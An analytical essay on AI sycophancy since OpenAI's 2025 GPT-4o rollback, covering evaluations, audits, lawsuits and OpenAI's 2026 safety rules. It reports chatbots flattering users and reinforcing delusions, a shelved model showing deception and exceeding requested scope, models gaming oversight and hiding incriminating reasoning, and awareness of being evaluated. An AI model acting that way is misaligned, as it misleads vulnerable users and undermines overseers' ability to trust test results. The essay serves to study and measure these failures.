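OpenAI then added tests for some of the more serious harms people had linked to flattery. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced one set of tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and another for mental health. By May 2026, OpenAI was testing the model in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad replies. It reported the share of all the model's replies that stayed within OpenAI's rules, whereas its standard tests checked only the last reply.

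A high share can still leave long conversations risky. Suppose that 98% of replies are acceptable and that each failure is independent of the others. In a conversation with 50 replies, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real failures probably cluster, because a model that has begun to agree with someone's delusion is likely to continue. Bad replies would then be concentrated in fewer conversations.

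Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, had a different complaint about OpenAI's mental health tests. They measured only whether a reply broke the company's policy, but he cared most about whether it "helps versus harms the user". The objection applies to flattery too. Telling someone that a hopeless business plan is genius breaks no rule about self-harm or emotional dependence. These tests can't replace a test for sycophancy, because a model could flatter users this way constantly and still score perfectly.

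The live trial of GPT-5.5 Instant improved on the A/B test that HH won. OpenAI checked for undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance during the trial, and saw no increase. In simulated conversations, however, the model did somewhat worse on emotional reliance than the previous model. OpenAI reported that the difference wasn't statistically significant, released the model, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

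A drop in quality that isn't statistically significant can still be real, especially if the test is small. Suppose bad replies rise from 5% to 8% in tests of 300 replies each. The standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the 3-point rise falls short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors. But if the rise is real, the model gives bad replies 60% more often.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether hands-on testers have more influence than they did in April 2025. The best evidence would be a case in which they objected to a model that did well on everything else and OpenAI listened, but no such case is public. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring, and adversarial auditing, which means deliberately trying to expose bad behaviour. Auditors explore a model much as testers do in a vibe check, but they are usually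 looking for misconduct, whereas the Model Behavior team had noticed an unpleasant manner in HH.

The promise of an opt-in test group was the vaguest, since OpenAI planned to use one only "in some cases". Such a group might have helped in April. The users in the A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it as soon as they got it. People who volunteer to test early versions are probably more like the vocal users, and they could have explained what bothered them.

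OpenAI has become better at explaining its updates. In October 2025 it published test results comparing the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, and the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists scores that fell as well as those that rose. But the October comparison came out after the new version had launched, and few ChatGPT users will read a system card.

### How OpenAI uses ratings now

OpenAI never promised to stop training on users' ratings, and in its post of 2 May it still called the thumbs signal "often useful". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams in the war room concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. A company that accepts this diagnosis will naturally keep using the ratings but give them less weight.

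In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't explain how. It could have lowered the weight on ratings, ignored ratings from certain kinds of conversation, or stopped using them as a direct reward. The difference matters because if OpenAI only lowered the weight, it could easily raise it again when it wanted more users. Altman's request four months later for better use of user signals suggests that OpenAI had not stopped using them.

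For GPT-5, OpenAI also used a measure of sycophancy as a reward signal, so training directly discouraged flattery. This addresses the cause more than a rollback does, but an imperfect measure could still let subtle flattery through, as in the earlier example of a penalty.

Some of OpenAI's other uses of feedback are safer. It tests models on past conversations in which users reported factual errors, after removing identifying details. Users only help choose the questions. Another model with web access checks the facts, so an answer can't score higher by pleasing anyone. This is close to Mowshowitz's 2025 recommendation to use feedback to assess models rather than reward them.

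He pointed out a flaw in this test too. Its questions come from older models' failures, which gives a new model a small advantage. Suppose an old model and a new one each get a random 10% of questions wrong and always repeat their mistakes. On a test made entirely from the old model's errors, the old model would fail every question and the new one would fail about 10%, even though the two are equally accurate.

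### Why GPT-4o was hard to replace

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and pushed back against delusional thinking. But some users who found it cold felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Heath reports in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had not expected such a strong reaction, and that it changed how the company planned to shut down models.

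The protests were an imperfect measure of how much people wanted flattery. Some users were annoyed about lower usage limits or thought the new model was less capable. People can also miss a familiar, friendly way of writing without wanting false praise.

Still, attachment made this correction much harder than the one in April. Hardly anyone had time to grow attached to HH in four days, but people had been using versions of GPT-4o for 15 months. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. Another 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The analysis couldn't show how many of them would have had the same problems without ChatGPT.

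A flattering model can also change who is left to give feedback. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot starts praising everyone, and half of its 1,000 users love this while the other half find it tiresome. Each month it loses 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. After six months, 443 of the first group and 266 of the second remain, so 62% of the remaining users love the praise. A blunter model that would have tied in an A/B test at the start would now clearly lose, although nobody has changed their mind. A company that waits to correct a flattering model may face this problem as well as the protests.

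OpenAI had good safety reasons to prefer GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI let paying customers choose a model that experts considered less safe. There was a case for doing so, because suddenly removing something a lonely person depends on can also hurt them.

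In mid-October, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. By then, users could choose among personalities, as OpenAI had promised in April. This lets users choose a warmer tone without OpenAI making the default model more flattering. But OpenAI would have to test each personality separately for sycophancy, since instructions to be friendly can also make a model more likely to agree with users.

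OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, nine and a half months after the rollback. Waiting made the retirement easier for OpenAI because most people had already moved to other models, but it kept GPT-4o available to the people most attached to it.

### Lawsuits and official pressure

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH. His parents sued the company for wrongful death that August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT had periodically suggested a crisis line to him, but had also discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him practical help in his final messages. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, without admitting that ChatGPT had caused his death.

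The Raine case, which people often mention alongside the April update, concerns how ChatGPT behaved before that update, so the update can't have contributed to it. The case is more relevant to whether OpenAI should have been satisfied with restoring an earlier version.

By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The families' claims about ChatGPT's role are allegations unless a court accepts them. Reporters at the New York Times had also found almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. This reporting is stronger evidence that such crises happened than a legal complaint would be, but it can't establish how many of them ChatGPT caused.

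Altman wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be underestimating the risk. They thought people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and some studies suggest that such people could make up 5% to 15% of the population.

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked the companies to test for these before releasing a model and to let outside auditors publish their findings without approval. The letter warned that the companies might be breaking state laws, but it was not a legal finding that any of them had done so.

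What the attorneys general asked for had been missing since the rollback. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law asked what OpenAI had changed in its models and training data, and what tests had shown that the changes worked.

It also asked how OpenAI had told users that HH might have validated their doubts or encouraged impulsive actions. Someone who had stopped taking a medicine because the model praised them for it would have needed to know that the praise came from a fault, and might never have read a post on OpenAI's website.

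OpenAI has since given outsiders much more access. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and publication. The assessments came too late to check the fixes while people were using GPT-4o. But assessors with this access could find out how OpenAI uses ratings now, if the company let them examine that part of its training.

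### GPT-6.1 Astra and the rules of 2026

OpenAI's clearest decision to hold back a model because of its behaviour came 17 months after the April update. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

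OpenAI had committed to making this sort of decision on 2 May 2025. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company a fair bit of credit for its restraint, but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The April update supports his argument, because OpenAI also decided by itself to release that update, and was wrong to do so.

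OpenAI had also begun to check models earlier. In April 2025, it ran its tests after finishing an update and before releasing it to users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra that September, describes an alignment test that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it. After passing, Astra models went through a period of restricted use before more employees could use them as coding agents, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

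The earlier checks make sense for models that can act on their own. HH could do harm only through conversations with people, so a check just before release would have been soon enough. An agent that can break into other computers could do damage while the company is still training or testing it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a pass-or-fail standard for models.

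In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought these rules together. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After a public release, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. A model must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which is some evidence that they have an effect.

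One of OpenAI's newer tests addresses the fear of approval-seeking AI more directly than any test for flattery. For GPT-6 Astra, the company measured how often the model reasoned in writing about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored, which it calls "metagaming". It also looked for "oversight gaming", where a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A model that aims at approval would have good reason to do both, while a model can flatter out of habit without doing either.

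The test can find only what a model writes down, and OpenAI revised the system card six days after publishing it to make this clearer. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was better than the previous model at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and less likely to include incriminating information. A lower rate of metagaming could therefore mean that a model thinks about its graders less, or only that it writes about them less.

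### Whether April 2025 led to these rules

OpenAI has given other reasons for the stricter rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) attributes the urgency to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. It doesn't mention the April 2025 update. The lessons of 2025 may have made it easier for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but this is a guess, based on how closely the decision matches the earlier promise.

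OpenAI treated the April update mainly as a product failure that had consequences for safety. It filed its post of 2 May under "Product", and Altman wrote on X, "We missed the mark". In the 2 May post, OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused much on people who used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", and promised to make them a more meaningful part of its safety work. In 2025 it described launching the update as "the wrong call", whereas it described the July 2026 break-in as a "warning shot". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI used the break-in to argue for stronger standards across the industry, while its 2025 promises had concerned only its own products.

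The rules of 2026 might not stop another update like HH. They apply mainly to OpenAI's most capable models, and HH was an update to a chat model that had been in use for almost a year. The alignment results that OpenAI emphasised for GPT-6 Astra concerned whether it respected security boundaries and stayed within the scope of its task. A chatbot can do both and still tell someone that a terrible idea is genius. To prevent that, OpenAI would still need a good sycophancy test for each update to its everyday models, and a limit on flattery it was willing to enforce even if users preferred the new version.

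## Whether chatbots now flatter less

Steven Adler tested ChatGPT for sycophancy soon after the rollback and published his results on 8 May 2025. He had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether ChatGPT could persuade people to vote a certain way. He called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that people were still a long way from making AI behave, according to his article's subtitle as reproduced in Gwern's *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory*.

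When Adler asked whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed", OpenAI had only edited the system prompt and restored GG. Neither step trained a model to be more honest.

Later models are a better test of the warnings from Adler, Harlan Stewart and Esben Kran that flattery might become harder to notice rather than rarer. ChatGPT seems to praise people less openly than it did. But many models still favour the user's side in less obvious ways, and there is much less evidence about whether this subtler bias has changed.

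### OpenAI's scores for GPT-5

OpenAI reported two measurements of sycophancy in its GPT-5 system card of August 2025. One was an offline evaluation, which used a fixed set of messages that resembled ordinary ChatGPT traffic and could draw out a bad reply. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, and gpt-5-main, which replaced it as the default, scored 0.052, or 64% lower. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 0.04, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects published results.

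The other measurement came from early A/B tests on real users, in which sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI called this result preliminary, but it is more convincing than the offline score because real conversations include requests that test designers may not anticipate. OpenAI was also now checking for sycophancy in A/B tests, the kind of test that HH had won.

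Neither comparison included HH. If the later GPT-4o was less sycophantic than HH, the total improvement since April 2025 was larger than these figures. A percentage fall also doesn't measure how much flattery was left. If 5% of conversations with GPT-4o had been sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave about 1.6%, which is still many conversations at ChatGPT's scale.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly to do well on a sycophancy score and then assessed it with a similar measure, which makes independent tests more important.

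In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the everyday version of the model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that this work led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. The figure covers ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would still overpraise a user's screenplay.

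### An audit through the chat window

Outside researchers usually test chatbots through an API, an interface for programmers, because they can automate the tests. But most people use ChatGPT in a chat window, where OpenAI can add its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the chat window.

The researchers started with 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. For the chat window tests, research assistants copied every message across by hand. This produced 56 conversations. Two assistants graded each of ChatGPT's replies for four good behaviours, including pushback and referring the user to help, and four bad ones, and rated each behaviour's strength from 1 to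 3.

In the chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o told the user, "You're not imagining a conspiracy", and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about tampering with vials. It then suggested adding a fake internal response denying everything.

Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but it still averaged a sycophancy score of nearly one per turn and flattered users more often than it pushed back. They counted mainly overt praise as sycophancy and graded the reinforcement of delusions separately. The score reflected strength as well as frequency, so an average near one could mean a mild compliment in every reply or a very strong one in every third.

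API tests correctly showed that GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o, but they exaggerated the difference that ordinary users saw. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as it did in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API.

The date of the test mattered even more. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 in the API showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by early October the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI's update of 3 October may explain the change. Kirgis and colleagues went too far in thinking that such changes made the attention to safety benchmarks "practically for naught", since a benchmark can still show which version was better. But people need to know which version they are using to apply the results.

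The audit was small, and the two assistants' grades correlated only moderately (0.41). Still, switching to either assistant's grades, or to a GPT-5 grader's, didn't change the main findings. The audit is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the most obvious bad behaviour and that plenty of praise remained.

### What the tests count as sycophancy

Other researchers measure quite different things under the name sycophancy. Meryl Ye and colleagues call it "a fragmented construct" in the title of their survey of experts, which *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so a single ranking of chatbots by sycophancy would be hard to interpret.

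In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions of 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. On average, the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

Selective argument is much closer to the subtle flattery that people feared than calling the user a genius is. Each argument can be true and politely worded, and the user may never notice what the chatbot left out. The chatbot was also more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks, so selective arguments had not replaced praise.

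Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies to compare them with this chatbot. The chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models did not tend to be more sycophantic than older ones. This is evidence against the fear that competition is steadily making chatbots more sycophantic, though it doesn't show that they are becoming less so.

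The effect on people's decisions was less worrying than the chatbot's arguments. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it, although 82.3% of the experts surveyed had predicted that AI advice would push them apart. When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less, and its advice did less to bring them together. Most of these decisions were fairly low in stakes, so the results are reassuring about ordinary advice but are much weaker evidence about the effect on someone with delusions.

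Cheng and colleagues measured how often models endorsed what the user had done, which a model can do without giving compliments. They compared 11 models with people. On posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the human consensus was against the writer. The team also ran experiments on personal conflicts. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that changing the tone while keeping the content the same did not affect the experimental results (Fortune, 2026).

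A developer who only removes the gushing tone may therefore leave the harmful part in place. This is the best reason to doubt that GPT-5's lower scores settle whether chatbots now flatter less, because Kirgis and colleagues mostly counted the kind of sycophancy that is easiest to notice.

Other tests measure whether a model gives up a correct position under pressure. *SPINE* (2026) counts giving way as sycophancy only if the model first showed that it held the correct position. All the models gave way more often as the conversation went on. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave way least. Models resisted pressure to fulfil unethical requests better than pressure to accept a false assumption, perhaps because developers have spent much longer training them to refuse harmful requests.

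It is sensible to check whether a model had the knowledge to answer correctly before calling its wrong answer sycophantic. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a small Llama model and a small Qwen model failed for different reasons. Llama mostly lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, while Qwen more often had it but agreed with the user anyway. A GPT model failed for both reasons. Teaching Llama more facts might lower its apparent sycophancy without making it any better at disagreeing with people, and would lower Qwen's much less.

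Counting how often a model changes its answer can also be misleading. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then asks "Are you sure?" after every answer. Both models change 20 answers, so they have the same flip rate. The first corrects 10 mistakes and changes 10 correct answers to wrong ones, so it still has 60 right. The second changes 20 correct answers to wrong ones and is left with 40 right.

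Some evidence suggests that models are becoming more agreeable. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Vladimir Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses change over time. Almost half had disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses had grown, including agreeing with users.

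That seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models, but both could be right, because they compared first replies and sycophancy often appears later. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight models in longer conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures that graders cited came after the first reply, as did 99% of the most severe ones. A model could easily begin with more balanced advice than its predecessor and still give in to the user just as often by the tenth message.

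### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on sycophancy in actual use. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in roughly 38,000 of them, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives.

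Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. By this measure, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophancy. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships.

Spirituality had the higher rate, but Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they produced more sycophantic conversations in total. They made up 12% of all requests for guidance, and

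0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03

so sycophantic conversations about relationships were about 3% of the whole, or a third of all the sycophancy found. Claude typically heard only one side of a quarrel and agreed that the other person was to blame. It also helped some users find romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. The figure for spirituality may partly reflect how hard it is for a grader to tell agreement from respect for someone's faith.

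People pushed back on Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Across the guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. This fits the laboratory tests of pressure, but pushback may not have caused all of the difference, since people may also argue more over the kinds of problem that Claude handles badly.

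Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. The grades didn't depend on users' approval, which avoids the most direct problem with OpenAI's thumbs ratings. But Anthropic's models wrote the replies, graded them in training and measured the sycophancy, so a form of flattery that Claude doesn't recognise could appear in the replies and be missed in both the grading and the measurement.

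For the final test, Anthropic used thumbs feedback only to find real conversations, shared by users through the thumbs buttons, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Newer models then continued these conversations as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships and also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing, much as Josh Whiton had asked GPT-4o about his IQ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user excessively, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information.

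Choosing conversations in which older models failed gives a newer model some advantage, as it did in OpenAI's test of factual errors. But a model tends to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be its own, which made it harder for the newer models to respond differently. Anthropic also changed many other things between versions and didn't claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

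These results can't show whether Claude flatters people less than ChatGPT does. Anthropic's 9% is a share of real requests for guidance, while GPT-4o's 0.145 came from prompts that OpenAI picked because they might cause trouble. The companies also used different graders and definitions.

On 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests because of the April update. In its study, Anthropic gave users' wellbeing as its reason and didn't mention GPT-4o. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so it had less need of OpenAI's failure as a reason to test.

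### Disagreeing for show

A developer can lower a sycophancy score by making a model disagree more, even when the user is right. Suppose a test asks questions with two equally reasonable answers, A and B, and mentions which one the user prefers. Three invented models behave like this:

| Model | Chooses A when the user prefers A | Chooses A when the user prefers B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
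| Flatterer | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Contrarian | 10% | 90% | −80 points |

If the test counts only how often a model agrees with the user, the contrarian looks best, because it agrees just 10% of the time. But the user's opinion influences the contrarian's answers as strongly as the flatterer's. The developer should aim for a difference of zero rather than the lowest possible rate of agreement.

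Even an average difference of zero can be misleading. A model that flatters people about politics and contradicts them about philosophy could average zero, even though users' views influence its answers on both. Developers therefore need to look at the size of the difference on each question before averaging.

*FIGS* tests for this sort of overcorrection. It has 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves some support and a model can fail by being cold. At first, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of the eight failed at most 5.5% of the scenarios that called for support.

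The researchers then added a system prompt that told the models to be factual. Every model became clearly less sycophantic, but across all 500 conversations, failures to give proper support rose significantly in seven of the eight models, and 51% of the new failures were severe. The paper calls this opposite kind of failure "the paternalism trap". For example, someone who has calmly decided not to lend money to a relative again might get a lecture about seeing the other side.

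A system prompt can change how readily a model agrees, which helps explain why OpenAI's overnight change to the prompt could reduce GPT-4o's flattery so quickly. But a prompt doesn't give the model better judgment about when agreement is right.

People can also mistake a colder tone for honesty. Surge AI reported that some users found GPT-5 "stiff and robotic", but a chatbot can sound that way and still take someone's side in every argument, just as it can warmly tell them that they owe their sister an apology.

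A model might also learn to criticise only what doesn't matter. For example, it could tell someone with a hopeless business plan to use a clearer font on their slides and launch next month. A grader looking for pushback would find some, but the user would still get the advice they wanted. Graders should therefore check whether the model's criticism changes what it recommends.

Researchers don't all agree that sycophancy should fall to zero. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment by Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo that measures how sycophantic leading models are and how people respond to different amounts of it. Their group isn't convinced the case against sycophancy is complete. Encouragement can help someone finish difficult work, and the harm depends heavily on what the model is encouraging.

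### What a falling score can hide

The main difficulty in testing the warnings about subtler flattery is that a sycophancy score depends on how well the grader recognises it:

measured rate = real rate × share that the grader catches

Suppose an old model flatters people in 10% of its replies and the grader catches 90% of this. The measured rate is 9%. A new model's measured rate is 2.8%, a fall of 69%, which is the same as the fall that OpenAI reported for its free users. The real improvement depends on how much the grader still catches:

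| Share caught in the new model (invented) | Real rate of flattery | Real fall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% | 69% |
| 45% | 6.2% | 38% |
| 28% | 10% | None |

The last row shows the case that worried Stewart and Adler. It would take a very large drop in the grader's accuracy, so it probably didn't happen with GPT-5, especially since human graders also found less open praise. The middle row is harder to dismiss, because training against a sycophancy score removes the flattery that the grader catches most easily and leaves flattery that tends to be harder to catch.

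Better graders would help, but researchers can also use tests that don't require anyone to recognise flattery. They can give a model the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and see whether it supports both, as Naveed and Fain did. If it does, the contradiction shows that the model is siding with whoever is asking, even if each reply looks reasonable on its own.

A chatbot that recognises a flattery test could flatter less during the test than in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* tested for deception, not flattery, and found that GPT-5 showed awareness that its alignment was being evaluated in 14% of samples. Apollo Research couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than in ordinary use, but within each type of test, it found no consistent link between this awareness and whether the model deceived people.

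Most tests are also much shorter than the conversations that have caused the greatest concern. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) mentions a ChatGPT user who became convinced over 300 hours of conversation that he had made a discovery. Kirgis and colleagues stopped after 20 turns and used ChatGPT's temporary chats, so they couldn't test the effect of memory.

Memory can make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, depending on its role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine leading models with and without information about the user. Personal details generally made the models more emotionally validating. They also made models acting as advisers more willing to challenge the user's assumptions, but models acting as social peers abandoned their positions significantly more often. A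 developer who tested only requests for advice could wrongly conclude that memory makes a model more independent in every role.

To find out whether flattery has declined, researchers could compare old and new models in long conversations, using a test their developers had not seen. They would need to reverse the user's position in half of the conversations and include some users with months of stored memories. They should also check what each model finally recommends, since a user who hears three objections and then gets the answer they wanted may be no better off than one who hears only praise.
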